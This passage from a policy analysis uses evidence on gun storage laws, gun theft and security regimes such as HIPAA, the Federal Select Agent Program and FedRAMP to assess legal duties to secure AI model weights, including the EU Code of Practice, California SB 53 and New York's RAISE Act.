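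The owner in this example is twice as likely to have a child shoot somebody as to face a charge, and most parents would consider the shooting far worse. If the risk of a shooting doesn't persuade someone to lock up a gun, the risk of a charge probably won't either. Casey Mercer, whose three-year-old daughter in Louisiana killed herself with a pistol he had left on a sofa, told the reporters that fear of jail "wouldn't have made it different for me". The prosecutor decided against charges partly because she thought a criminal case would change nothing. But parents in this position have already failed to prevent a shooting, so their cases can't show how many other parents the law has made more careful.

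Publicity could make the risk of prosecution seem larger than it is. The Crumbley verdicts were national news in early 2024, but there seems to be no study of whether parents changed how they stored guns afterwards. In national surveys by Miller and colleagues, parents stored guns less carefully in 2024 than in 2021, but other things changed in those years too, and storage might have got even worse without the trials.

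A law may also work by changing what people consider normal. Deborah Azrael, who has worked on many of the household surveys, told KERA News that storage laws can signal that responsible owners lock up their guns. This effect wouldn't require many prosecutions, but people would have to know about the law, and most owners in CAP states do not.

Harsher penalties have some support. In 2020 RAND recommended that states consider making it a felony to give children access to guns, according to The Trace. The best-known older test is Daniel Webster and Marc Starnes's 2000 study of accidental gun deaths among children under 15 from 1979 to 1997. In Florida, which allowed felony charges, such deaths fell by 51 per cent after its law. The other 14 states with CAP laws showed no statistically clear effect. Florida's result alone cannot establish that the felony penalty caused the fall, because the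 law also drew publicity and the state's death rate had been unusually high beforehand.

Milwaukee's experience is also inconclusive. Its prosecutors have pursued felony charges since 2017, but about half of Wisconsin's accidental shootings involving children still happen there. The high number of shootings may be why prosecutors charge so many parents. Overall, there is only weak evidence that felony penalties prevent shootings, and even weaker evidence that rare prosecutions do.

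### What a prosecutor would need in a case about model weights

Penalties could matter more to an AI company than to a parent, because a fine adds little to a parent's fear of losing a child. So few organizations hold advanced closed-weight models that a regulator could also inspect them all without waiting for an accident, as regulators do in some other dangerous industries.

A law that relied on prosecutors alone would probably work even less well for weights than for guns. A shooting brings police to the house, where they find the unlocked gun. If a theft of weights went undetected, prosecutors would have nothing to react to, however severe the penalty. They might also hesitate to charge a company that a foreign intelligence agency had robbed, because the company would be a victim too.

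The record of charges against felons suggests defining the offence by specific facts that are easy to prove. Prosecutors charged nearly all of them because the crime was simply having the gun. Similarly, it would be easier to prove that a company kept weights on an unencrypted laptop, or let an unapproved employee copy them, than that its security as a whole was unreasonable. Rules this specific would need frequent updating, and a company could follow them all and still be vulnerable to theft.

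Inspections would also help prove negligence in the cases that still depend on it. The police warning in 2023 made it hard for Gray to argue that he had not known the risk. A company that left a weakness unrepaired after an inspector reported it in writing would have the same difficulty, even if nobody ever discovered a theft.

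## Data on stolen guns

CAP laws mostly deal with children in the home, but someone who steals model weights is more like a burglar. Figures on stolen guns are therefore a better guide to how much careless holders contribute to crimes by strangers.

### How many guns thieves take

*Gun theft from private citizens in the US 2020–2024* (Hemenway, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2024 survey of 4,059 gun owners, 47 of whom said they had had a gun stolen in the past five years. After weighting, that is 1.4 per cent of owners, or about 200,000 owners a year, but with so few victims the true number could plausibly be from 130,000 to 260,000. *Whose guns are stolen?* (Hemenway, Azrael and Miller, 2017), which used an earlier survey, found that 2.4 per cent of owners had had a gun stolen and estimated that thieves took 380,000 guns a year. The two totals are not directly comparable,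 because the older one counts guns and the newer one counts owners, some of whom lost several guns.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that regulates guns, provides a third figure, based on police reports. Its *Firearm Thefts and Losses* counts 1.06 million guns reported stolen between 2019 and 2023. Private citizens owned 95 per cent of them, or about 203,000 a year. Licensed dealers and other gun businesses accounted for 3 per cent and interstate shipments for 2 per cent.

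Many owners don't report thefts to the police. In the 2024 survey, 68 per cent of victims said they had. The National Policing Institute's *Lost and Stolen Firearms Reporting Research & Policy Analysis* explains how ATF allowed for unreported thefts when it estimated that thieves took 266,000 guns a year from 2017 to 2021. ATF assumed that owners report 75 per cent of thefts, but added only a quarter to the number reported. It should have added a third, which gives about 283,000. Applying the survey's 68 per cent rate to the newer police figures gives about 300,000 a year.

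### Which owners lose guns

Among owners who kept at least one gun loaded and unlocked, 2.3 per cent had had a gun stolen in the previous five years, compared with 0.6 per cent of those who kept every gun locked and unloaded. The corresponding figures in the 2015 survey were 4.1 and 1.0 per cent. Theft was also more common among owners who had carried a loaded handgun in the past month (2.9 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent of those who had not) and among those who stored a gun in a car (4.1 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent).

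Locks may not explain the whole difference. Hemenway and colleagues asked how owners store their guns now, not whether the stolen gun had been locked up. People who leave guns loaded and unlocked may also live in places with more burglary, or carry their guns more often. But some victims probably bought a safe after the theft, which would make locks look less useful than they are.

Sixty per cent of the thefts in the 2024 survey took place in the owner's home and 15 per cent in the owner's car. *Keeping Firearms Out of the Wrong Hands* (Burch, Clouse and Pietenpol, 2024) cites an analysis of police data from cities in 38 states, where slightly over half of the guns stolen in 2022 came from cars, up from about a quarter in 2010. The two findings may not conflict, because the survey also covers rural and suburban owners, and 15 per cent of its 47 victims is only about seven people.

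*Prevalence, correlates, and patterns of leaving firearms unattended in vehicles* (Testa, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,856 gun owners in early 2026, in which 27 per cent said they at least occasionally leave a gun in an unattended vehicle. Only about a fifth of those owners use a device designed for storing guns. The reason they most often ranked first was that they could not legally take the gun into a place such as their work. A ban on guns in a building can therefore lead owners to leave them somewhere less secure outside it. Similarly, a strict rule for a developer's main data centre could lead researchers to keep copies of the weights in less secure places.

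Owners who had already had a gun stolen were more likely than other owners to leave one in a vehicle, with adjusted odds about two and a half times as high. Their habits may have led to the first theft, and the loss had evidently not made them more careful than other owners.

### How much crime involves stolen guns

California requires its police to report every crime gun they recover. Laqueur, McCort and colleagues (2023), in *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, compared records of 381,213 such guns from 2010 to 2021 with the state's theft reports. Owners had reported about 8 per cent of these guns as stolen before police recovered them. In San Francisco and Sacramento, the share reached 15 to 17 per cent in several years.

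In a 2016 national survey of prisoners, 6 per cent of those who had a gun during their offence said they had stolen it, a similarly low figure. Another 43 per cent had got it on the illicit market, 25 per cent from a family member or friend or as a gift, and 7 per cent had bought it from a licensed dealer under their own name.

Both figures probably understate theft's role. The California figure leaves out thefts that owners never reported. If a third of thefts go unreported, 8 per cent becomes about 12 per cent. The California figure probably also misses most thefts in other states, where dealers had first sold 29 per cent of the crime guns that California police recovered in 2021. The prisoners described only how they got the gun themselves, and someone who buys a gun from a street dealer may not know that a burglar sold it to the dealer. If every gun from the illicit market had been stolen,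 theft would account for 49 per cent of the prisoners' guns instead of 6 per cent.

The California share is lower for violent crime alone, at 6 to 7 per cent from 2010 to 2018 and just under 4 per cent in 2021. Most guns the police recover come from weapon offences, such as illegal possession, not robberies or shootings.

According to UC Davis, a California handgun reported stolen is about nine times as likely to be used in a crime as one not reported lost or stolen. Police recovered 15 per cent of the guns reported stolen in the state over the study period. Preventing a theft therefore keeps a gun out of a group that is unusually likely to be used in crime, but stolen guns are still a minority of the guns that criminals use.

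### Storage laws and gun theft

In 2017, Hemenway and colleagues could not find any journal article on the relationship between gun storage and gun theft in the United States. The later surveys support only indirect conclusions about storage laws. Testa's team found that the odds of leaving guns in vehicles more often were about a third lower for owners in states with the strictest gun laws than for owners in the laxest states. That comparison covers all of a state's gun laws together, and owners in strict states may have been more careful even without those laws.

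Burch and colleagues describe more direct evidence that a law can increase theft, from research by Donohue and others. Gun thefts and violence rose in cities after their states made it easier to carry a gun in public. If more people carry guns, more guns end up in cars and bags where thieves can take them. This suggests that, for a custodial duty over model weights, limiting how many copies exist and where holders take them could matter as much as how well they secure each copy.

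### Duties to report a missing gun

By the end of 2023, 15 states and the District of Columbia required owners to report a stolen gun, and in most cases a lost one. Deadlines ranged from immediately to seven days. In a more recent article, carried by the television station KVIA, The Trace counts 17 states.

Supporters of reporting laws mainly want to catch straw purchasers, who buy guns for people who cannot legally do so. When police trace such a gun to its buyer, the buyer can say somebody stole it. That excuse is much less convincing if the law required the buyer to report the theft and the buyer never did. Jim Smallwood, a Colorado state senator, objected that the gun is already in the wrong hands by the time an owner reports it, and that the law makes criminals of people who have been robbed.

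Everytown's *Report Lost and Stolen Guns* cites two studies in support of laws that require people to report lost and stolen guns. The economist Leo Kahane found 46 per cent less illegal movement of traced guns out of states with a reporting duty than out of states without one. Daniel Webster and colleagues found that guns bought in states with the duty were 30 per cent less likely to turn up after a crime in another state.

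These are large effects for such lightly enforced laws. One state's fine for a first offence is $25, and police officials told Burch and colleagues that minor penalties lead to little or no enforcement. Some police agencies barely investigate a report of a stolen gun unless the theft was part of a more serious crime. States with a reporting duty also tend to have other strict gun laws, so it is hard to separate the effects of each law. Webster's team adjusted for several differences between states, but found similar associations for purchase permits and strong regulation of dealers.

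A fall in trafficking from one state doesn't necessarily mean less crime, because traffickers can buy their guns in another. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found no study of reporting laws that met its standard for measuring effects on outcomes such as violent crime. According to Burch and colleagues, RAND's 2023 review found none either.

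A randomised trial in Los Angeles gives better evidence that owners respond to a reminder. During the ten-day waiting period, officials sent some gun buyers a letter saying that the authorities had a record of the purchase and that buyers had to report any theft or transfer. Those buyers later reported guns stolen at a rate of 18 per 1,000, more than twice the rate among buyers who got no letter. The letter may have led honest owners to report real thefts, but it may also have led straw purchasers to protect themselves by reporting thefts that never happened.

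In Washington State, by contrast, an owner may be criminally liable if someone barred from having guns obtains the owner's lost or stolen gun, but can avoid that liability by reporting the theft within five days. A similar rule for model weights would give companies a reason to report thefts and would reduce the fear of lawsuits that can discourage companies from looking for them.

### Gun dealers

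Licensed dealers resemble AI companies more than households do, because the government knows who they are and can inspect them. They must report a missing gun within 48 hours of discovering that it is gone. ATF's *2025 Federal Firearms Licensee Theft/Loss Report* counts 10,383 missing guns, of which 3,163 were stolen. The other 7,220 were "losses", meaning the business had recorded receiving the gun but could not say where it had gone.

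Ten dealers and pawnbrokers reported 2,093 missing guns, and the worst 100 reported 5,182, half the national total. The country has about 66,000 dealers and pawnbrokers, so inspectors could concentrate on very few of them.

Many of the "lost" guns are probably bookkeeping errors. By the end of 2023, police had recovered about 35 per cent of the guns stolen from licensed businesses in 2022 and 2023, but under 3 per cent of those reported lost. But a business with poor records may also fail to notice a real theft. ATF says that businesses are less likely to report losses when nobody inspects them, and reported losses were lowest in 2020 and 2021, when ATF carried out fewer inspections. A reporting duty for AI model weights would probably have the same weakness, since a company that doesn't track its copies can't report that one is missing.

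Thefts that may have involved an employee were unusually large. In 2025, businesses lost 466 guns in 22 such thefts, about 21 per theft. The 170 thefts in which someone walked or ran off with a gun averaged little more than one gun each.

ATF's security advice to dealers consists of recommendations, according to its *Firearm Thefts* (2023). It would be difficult to tell from yearly totals whether a security rule for dealers worked. The number of guns stolen in burglaries of licensed businesses fell by 62 per cent between 2017 and 2021, rose by 61 per cent by 2023, and was down to 1,748 in 2025. A state that passed a rule just before thefts happened to fall could easily wrongly credit the rule. Even a rule that stopped every theft from a licensed business would prevent only about 3 per cent of reported gun thefts.

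### The formula applied to gun theft

The formula *s* × *c* × *k* × (1 − *r*) roughly estimates how much a storage law could reduce gun crime by preventing theft. None of the four factors is known precisely, so each needs a range.

- *s*, the share of gun crime that depends on a gun stolen from its owner, is probably between 10 and 50 per cent. The lower figure is close to California's after an allowance for unreported thefts, and the upper one assumes that every gun on the illicit market was stolen.
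- *c*, the share of owners who lock up their guns because of the law, might be 2 to 20 per cent. The household surveys found differences of about five percentage points at most in recent comparisons of states, so 20 per cent is generous.
- *k*, the share of thefts that locking prevents, might be 25 to 75 per cent. The top of the range assumes that locks explain the entire difference between the safest and least safe owners in the 2024 survey.
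- *r*, the share of blocked criminals who get another gun, might be 20 to 90 per cent. No source here measures it.

Criminals have alternatives to stolen guns. Laqueur and colleagues found that "ghost guns", which people assemble privately from parts without serial numbers, went from almost none of California's crime guns before 2015 to about 20 per cent in 2021. The share of crime guns previously reported stolen fell towards the end of that period. The researchers suggest that criminals may be replacing stolen guns with ghost guns, though they note that burglary and other theft also fell during the pandemic. Guns also come in from other states, and *State Firearm Laws and Interstate Transfer of Guns in the USA, 2006–2016* concludes that they tend to move from states with fewer restrictions to states with more.

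| Case | *s* | *c* | *k* | *r* | Fall in gun crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every factor unfavourable | 10% | 2% | 25% | 90% | 0.005% |
| Middling values | 25% | 5% | 50% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Every factor favourable | 50% | 20% | 75% | 20% | 6% |
| Middling, but every careless owner complies | 25% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 4% |
| The same, but other guns are easy to get | 25% | 60% | 50% | 90% | 0.8% |

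The last two cases set *c* at 60 per cent because roughly that share of owners leave at least one gun unlocked, and the law cannot change the behaviour of those who already lock up all their guns.

Schell and colleagues estimated that firearm homicide fell by 9 per cent after states passed CAP laws. Even the most favourable case here gives a smaller reduction, so a fall in theft probably explains little of their result. The formula may understate the benefit somewhat, because guns are stolen disproportionately from careless owners and one stolen gun can change hands several times and be used in several crimes. Correcting for this would still leave the middle estimate of 0.3 per cent far below 9 per cent.

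In the final case, every careless owner obeys the law and locks prevent half of all thefts, yet more than 99 per cent of gun crime continues. An inspector who measured only compliance would call that law a success. A duty to secure model weights could also be widely obeyed yet prevent little misuse if most misusers did not need stolen weights or could easily find a similar model. It would prevent more misuse if the model had dangerous abilities that people could not get elsewhere.

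## Security rules for organisations that hold dangerous or sensitive things

Laboratories, hospitals and data companies have security staff and budgets, as AI developers do. Four American regimes require such organisations to secure what they hold, and there is some record of the results. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined the regimes for health records and cloud services, along with six others.

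| Regime | The holder's duty | Who checks | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State breach-notification laws | Tell people when somebody may have obtained their personal data | Nobody routinely; state attorneys general can act after a breach | Fines and, in some states, lawsuits by the people affected |
| Federal Select Agent Program (dangerous pathogens and toxins) | Register, admit only vetted people, keep an inventory, report every theft, loss or release | Federal inspectors | Suspension or loss of registration, fines, referral to the FBI |
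| HIPAA (health records) | Assess the risks to patients' data and protect it | A small federal office, through audits and after complaints or breaches | Fines, public listing of large breaches, prosecution in the worst cases |
| FedRAMP (cloud services for federal agencies) | Meet the security standard for the service's risk tier | Independent assessors, with regular automated scans | Suspension or loss of permission to serve agencies |

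### Breach-notification laws

Between 2003 and 2018, every US state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when their personal data had been lost or stolen. Legislators hoped that people would then protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit reports, and that companies would improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of a breach. A similar law for model weights could work only through its effect on companies, because the people a stolen model might harm cannot disable it the way they can cancel a stolen bank card.

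The best-known estimate comes from *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), which compared states before and after they adopted a law, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It found a 6.1 per cent reduction in identity theft, but the estimate varied across drafts and methods. An earlier full draft put the reduction at 5.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 9.8, or at about 4 per cent when analysing complaints per head instead of the logarithm of the total. A still earlier version, with data up to 2007, found only 2 per cent, as Schneier discussed in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

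The researchers describe this as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the complaints they counted covered identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets. They report that breaches at companies caused at most 35 per cent of the cases with a known cause. If the whole 6.1 per cent fall came from breaches, identity theft caused by breaches must have fallen by at least 17 per cent. That seems a large effect for laws that worked partly through letters telling people about breaches. In one survey they cite, 44 per cent of identity theft victims had ignored such letters, and after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than a tenth of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.

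Later studies disagree about whether the laws made companies more secure. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches. Other researchers compared firms before and after the laws and found fewer breaches. Breach counts are hard to interpret because companies could keep quiet about a breach until the law made them report it. So the number of known breaches can rise when a law takes effect, even if security has improved.

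What breach notification laws require may matter more than whether they exist. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimated the effects of separate provisions on identity theft reports over twenty years. Reports fell by about 10 per cent where companies had to notify a state regulator, and by about the same where the duty covered encrypted data. The basic duty to notify customers and the right to sue each reduced reports by only 3 to 5 per cent. Where companies had to disclose even breaches they considered low-risk, reports rose by about 5 per cent, perhaps because worried customers became more likely to complain. An earlier study of California, *Do data breach notification laws reduce medical identity theft?* (Kesari, 2022), found 3.5 fewer reports of medical identity theft per 100,000 people after the state changed its standards in 2016.

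States choose which provisions to adopt and may add several at once, so the estimates for individual provisions are less reliable than the overall estimate. If Kesari is right about regulators, though, the finding would suit AI. A developer could tell a regulator about a theft in confidence, whereas a public notice might reveal a weakness the developer had not yet fixed.

Fear of losing customers seems a weak incentive to protect data. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied the theft of 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot in 2014. They compared 188 of its stores within three miles of a rival Lowe's with 114 that were farther away, assuming that angry customers could more easily leave the first group. They detected no fall in sales over the following ten weeks. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about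 16 per cent, but visits, which they measured more precisely, probably fell by no more than 5 per cent.

An AI company might lose even fewer customers after a breach than a shop would. Home Depot's customers were the victims of its breach, but people who pay to use a model may suffer no harm when somebody copies its weights. Home Depot also apparently didn't know about the theft for months, until a journalist reported it, so a duty to disclose would have done nothing during that time.

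### Dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program oversees laboratories that hold materials such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered with the program and 8,902 people had permission to handle the materials. The FBI checks each person's records before they get access and again every three years. In 2024 it identified 18 people who were legally barred from access, mostly because they were in the country unlawfully or had a serious criminal conviction. Officials carried out 196 inspections that year and suspended or revoked no registrations.

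In 2024, laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases, a category that includes needle pricks and spills. One of the lost items was later found. The other eight were record-keeping problems, for example when somebody used up a sample without updating the inventory. The Federal Select Agent Program (2022) gave similar figures for 2018, with no thefts, 193 releases and eight losses, none of which the FBI linked to a crime.

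HHS and USDA, the two departments that run the programme, received 83 reports of theft, loss or release in the almost four years to the end of 2006, and 282 in 2024 alone. Fuller reporting probably explains much of this roughly 13-fold rise in the annual rate, since laboratories are unlikely to have become that much more careless. In 2024, 190 of the releases came from unregistered laboratories, which can come across a listed organism while testing a patient's sample.

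The absence of thefts does not show that the programme works, because no comparable group of laboratories operates without it and thefts might have been rare anyway. Even if the true average were one and a half thefts a year, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in either 2018 or 2024.

The inventory could also miss a theft. Bacteria and viruses reproduce, so an insider could take a trace of a culture and grow more elsewhere while every vial stayed in its place. Model weights can also be stolen without the original going missing, but a gun cannot. The FBI concluded that an army scientist with authorised access was behind the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, before the programme began.

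The programme may have reduced risk simply by giving laboratories a reason to stop holding the materials. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations withdrew, and the number registered mostly fell. Those that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the materials, and each had to prove it had destroyed them or passed them to another registered laboratory. A register of model weights could similarly prompt companies to delete old copies, although nobody could prove that no other copies remained.

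Regular inspection is feasible even for a group much larger than the frontier AI developers. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, taking an average of 19 working days for each.

### Health records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related organisations. According to Mitch and colleagues, the number of federal investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60, or about one for every 17,000 organisations. Complaints and breaches rose substantially over the same years.

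In the early years of enforcement, officials relied mainly on organisations' own assessments of their security. When the government began auditing a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. In 2024 the health department's inspector general judged the audits too narrow to show whether electronic records were well protected.

The rise in breaches does not prove that HIPAA failed, because hospitals also moved their records from paper to computers, which gave criminals more to steal. The law applied to the whole country, so researchers cannot compare states with and without it. But few of these organisations can have expected an inspection. HIPAA shows what happens when legislators create a duty and do not pay for enough inspectors, so it is a poor test of what a well-enforced duty could do.

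### An authorised cloud service and a capable state

Of the four regimes, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the closest to a certification scheme for companies that host model weights. Independent assessors examine a cloud service before federal agencies use it, and the standards are strictest for services where a breach would do the most damage.

Microsoft's cloud services had this authorisation in 2023, when hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of officials at the US State and Commerce departments. The hackers had one of Microsoft's signing keys, a secret file that let them forge credentials Microsoft's servers accepted. The State Department noticed the intrusion in its own logs and alerted Microsoft. The company could not determine how the hackers got the key, and a federal review board concluded that it could have prevented the intrusion.

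A signing key resembles model weights in that a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. One of the world's largest technology companies lost such a key without noticing.

A single case cannot show how well FedRAMP works overall, because nobody knows how many attacks its standards have stopped. But FedRAMP bases its tiers on how much harm a breach would do, whereas RAND bases its security levels for weights on who is attacking. A service can therefore meet FedRAMP's standard for very sensitive data without anyone having shown that it could stop an intelligence agency. A law requiring AI companies to obtain an ordinary cloud-security certificate would have the same gap.

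### Passing an audit and resisting an attacker

An auditor usually checks whether a company has the safeguards on a list. An attacker needs only one weakness, which may not be on the list, and can wait for it to appear. RAND's earlier study of model weights identified 38 routes of attack. Suppose a company has a 98 per cent chance of blocking each one, and that these chances are independent. An auditor would give it nearly full marks, but it would have only a 46 per cent chance of blocking all 38.

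The list may be out of date or incomplete. Mitch and colleagues report that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. The electricity industry largely wrote its own standards, which left out some practices that a leading standards body recommended. Checks can also miss weaknesses that are on the list. Researchers who tested the scanning tools behind payment-card certificates found that some missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses had received certificates.

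Audits are still much better than taking a company's word. The Department of Defense used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required measures, including multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The department has since required many contractors to undergo independent assessment. Audits seem to be good at finding this kind of omission, which ordinary criminals could also exploit.

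A test by hired attackers can prove that a weakness exists, but a failed break-in shows only that this team could not get in during the time it had. Hired testers normally work for a few weeks and obey the law, while a state can spend years on one target and may bribe or threaten an employee.

### RAND's options for AI developers

Of the eight regimes Mitch and colleagues studied, the others covered chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, payment cards, classified information and defence contractors' data. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. They concluded that a regime needs a capable body to run it, clear requirements, independent checks and a means of enforcement, and that it tends to work badly if any of these is weak.

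The electricity grid shows why security rules need enforcement. Its reliability standards were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made them enforceable in 2005, after the largest blackout in the grid's history. FedRAMP had legal force but too little capacity to approve services quickly, so some agencies used services it had not authorised. Officials can no longer enforce the chemical regime because its statute expired in 2023.

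Mitch and colleagues do not recommend a single model for AI. They set out four and rate them as follows.

| Option | Expected level of security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress imposes standards on developers of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Federal agencies use only models from authorised developers | Medium | Medium | Moderate |
| An industry body certifies its members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
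| Developers regulate themselves, with government help | Low | Low | Light |

The researchers advise choosing a regime according to how dangerous the models are and how far market pressure already makes companies careful. They think government standards may be justified if theft could lead to catastrophe. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they acknowledge that there is too little public data on the security of regulated organisations to say which regimes work best.

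The strictest option would sort developers by the computing power used to train their models. Developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to plan for attacks by states and let government teams test their defences. All covered developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million and could grow by, for instance, $5 million a day. The regulator could also suspend training or deployment.

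Two details of this plan look weak. Its tiers rely on computing power, which is a rough guide to danger, so a company that used distillation to build a small but capable model might fall into a lower tier. The plan also lists late reporting of an incident as a moderate violation, with an example fine of $100,000 to $500,000. A large developer might accept that fine to keep a theft quiet until after an important product launch or share sale. Regulators depend heavily on these reports, so the penalty for hiding a theft of weights should probably be far larger than the penalty for failing to prevent one.

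### The cost for small firms

Security costs do not shrink in proportion to a company's size. A programme costing $2 million a year would take 0.02 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20 per cent at one with sales of $10 million. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, regard the rules for classified information and defence data as serious barriers to government work. Some give up such work or never seek it. Small healthcare providers have struggled even to complete the risk assessments that HIPAA requires.

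Regulators can reduce this burden by setting looser standards for smaller firms, but a model stolen from a small firm is as dangerous as the same model stolen from a large one. It would make more sense to base the standard on how dangerous the model is rather than the firm's size, and to help small firms meet it. The federal government already offers small defence contractors free advice and training.

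Many small firms could also avoid the cost by using a model over the internet instead of keeping its weights. This would leave fewer copies to steal, much as fewer places held dangerous pathogens after some laboratories withdrew. This option would be less useful to customers whose data cannot leave their premises and to small developers that train their own advanced models. Strict rules could drive some of these developers out of the market, leaving the largest ones with less competition.

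### Counting thefts of a file

A laboratory can detect a stolen vial by counting its stock, but a company whose model weights are stolen still has its own copies, so the number of known thefts depends on how well companies look for them. Suppose thieves copy weights ten times in a decade and companies notice one theft. A new law then cuts thefts to five over the next decade but also improves monitoring, so companies notice three. The law would appear to have failed because known thefts tripled, even though actual thefts halved. A law that made companies afraid to look for thefts could appear to succeed because they would find fewer.

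Legislators did not introduce any of these four regimes at random, and thefts of model weights are probably too rare for a randomised trial to show whether a security duty reduces them. If 20 holders each had a 5 per cent chance of a theft every year, and a duty halved that risk for a randomly chosen ten, researchers would need about 65 thefts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That would take nearly 90 years, even if companies noticed every theft.

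A regulator would have to measure something more frequent than theft, such as how often testers can copy a harmless file the size of the model weights out of each company and how long the company takes to notice.

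## Legal texts and company policies on weight security

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to secure those models. California requires large developers to publish a plan for securing their weights and to follow it, and a similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. A bill in the US House of Representatives would apply California's approach nationwide and add outside auditors. None of these measures puts a general duty on the cloud companies and customers that also hold weights.

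### The European Union's security duty

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models. The Act presumes this applies to a model if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55(1)(d), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider is the company that puts the model on the European market, wherever it is based.

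The Act doesn't define "adequate". The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage of the Act, mentions leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and lists securing the weights as one way to comply. The details are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign to show they meet the Act's requirements.

Each signatory must list the attackers that its security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders and a non-state group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code assumes that this group already has major attack infrastructure but no access to the company, which is close to the attacker that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The signatory must also list any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. It decides whether those include a foreign intelligence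 agency, and must plan for one if they do.

Signatories to the Code must keep a register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, with alerts if somebody copies the weights to a device the company doesn't manage. They must encrypt the weights, decrypt them only in temporary memory, and recheck at least every six months which people and software may access them. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but it must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Code also cites RAND's study as guidance, which gives some regulatory force to lists that RAND offered only as benchmarks.

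A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing a model when a better one is free. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at something dangerous, and the exemption does not specify how to compare models with different strengths. The exemption also covers more models each time someone publishes the weights of a more capable one.

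Signatories must report a theft of weights within five days of learning of it or reasonably suspecting it, even without evidence that anyone has misused the weights.

### Enforcement in the EU

These obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). For models already on the market when the obligations began, enforcement starts in August 2027 (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

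The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would take a model off the European market, but it wouldn't retrieve a stolen copy.

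According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that enforcement for those companies focuses on whether they follow it. The Code therefore matters more in practice than the vague wording of Article 55.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk rules, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. That would give the unit about two to seven people per company, a far better ratio than HIPAA's investigators had. But testing what a model can do requires different skills from testing whether somebody can steal it. The Code leaves most security testing to the company and calls for independent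 reviewers only if the company's own expertise is inadequate.

### Published plans in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets no security standard. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders.

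The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that promises to encrypt every copy of its weights can be fined for a single unencrypted copy, while a promise of "industry-leading security" contains almost nothing that a court could check.

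The reporting duty has a larger gap, because SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovers a theft can keep it from the state until somebody is hurt, and even then the company may not know that the attacker used its model. By then, the authorities have lost their best chance to warn likely targets.

New York's RAISE Act also relies on published plans. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee them. Legislators had passed a bill with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the agreed amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

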